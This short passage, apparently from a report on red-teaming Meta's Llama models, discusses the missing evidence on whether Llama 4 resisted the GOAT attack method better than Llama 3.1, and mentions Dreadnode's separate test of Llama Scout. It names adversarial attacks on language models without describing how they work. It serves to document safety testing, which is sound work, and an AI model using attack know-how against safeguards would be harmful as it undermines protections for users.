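The announcement gave no success rates, so it does not show whether Llama 4 resisted GOAT any better than Llama 3.1 had. Dreadnode's later test of Llama Scout, one of the Llama 4 models, does not show this either, because the firm used its own attacks and a different judge. Meta did not publish a paper with a list of contributors at the time, and Canton Ferrer has no public credit for testing Llama 4.
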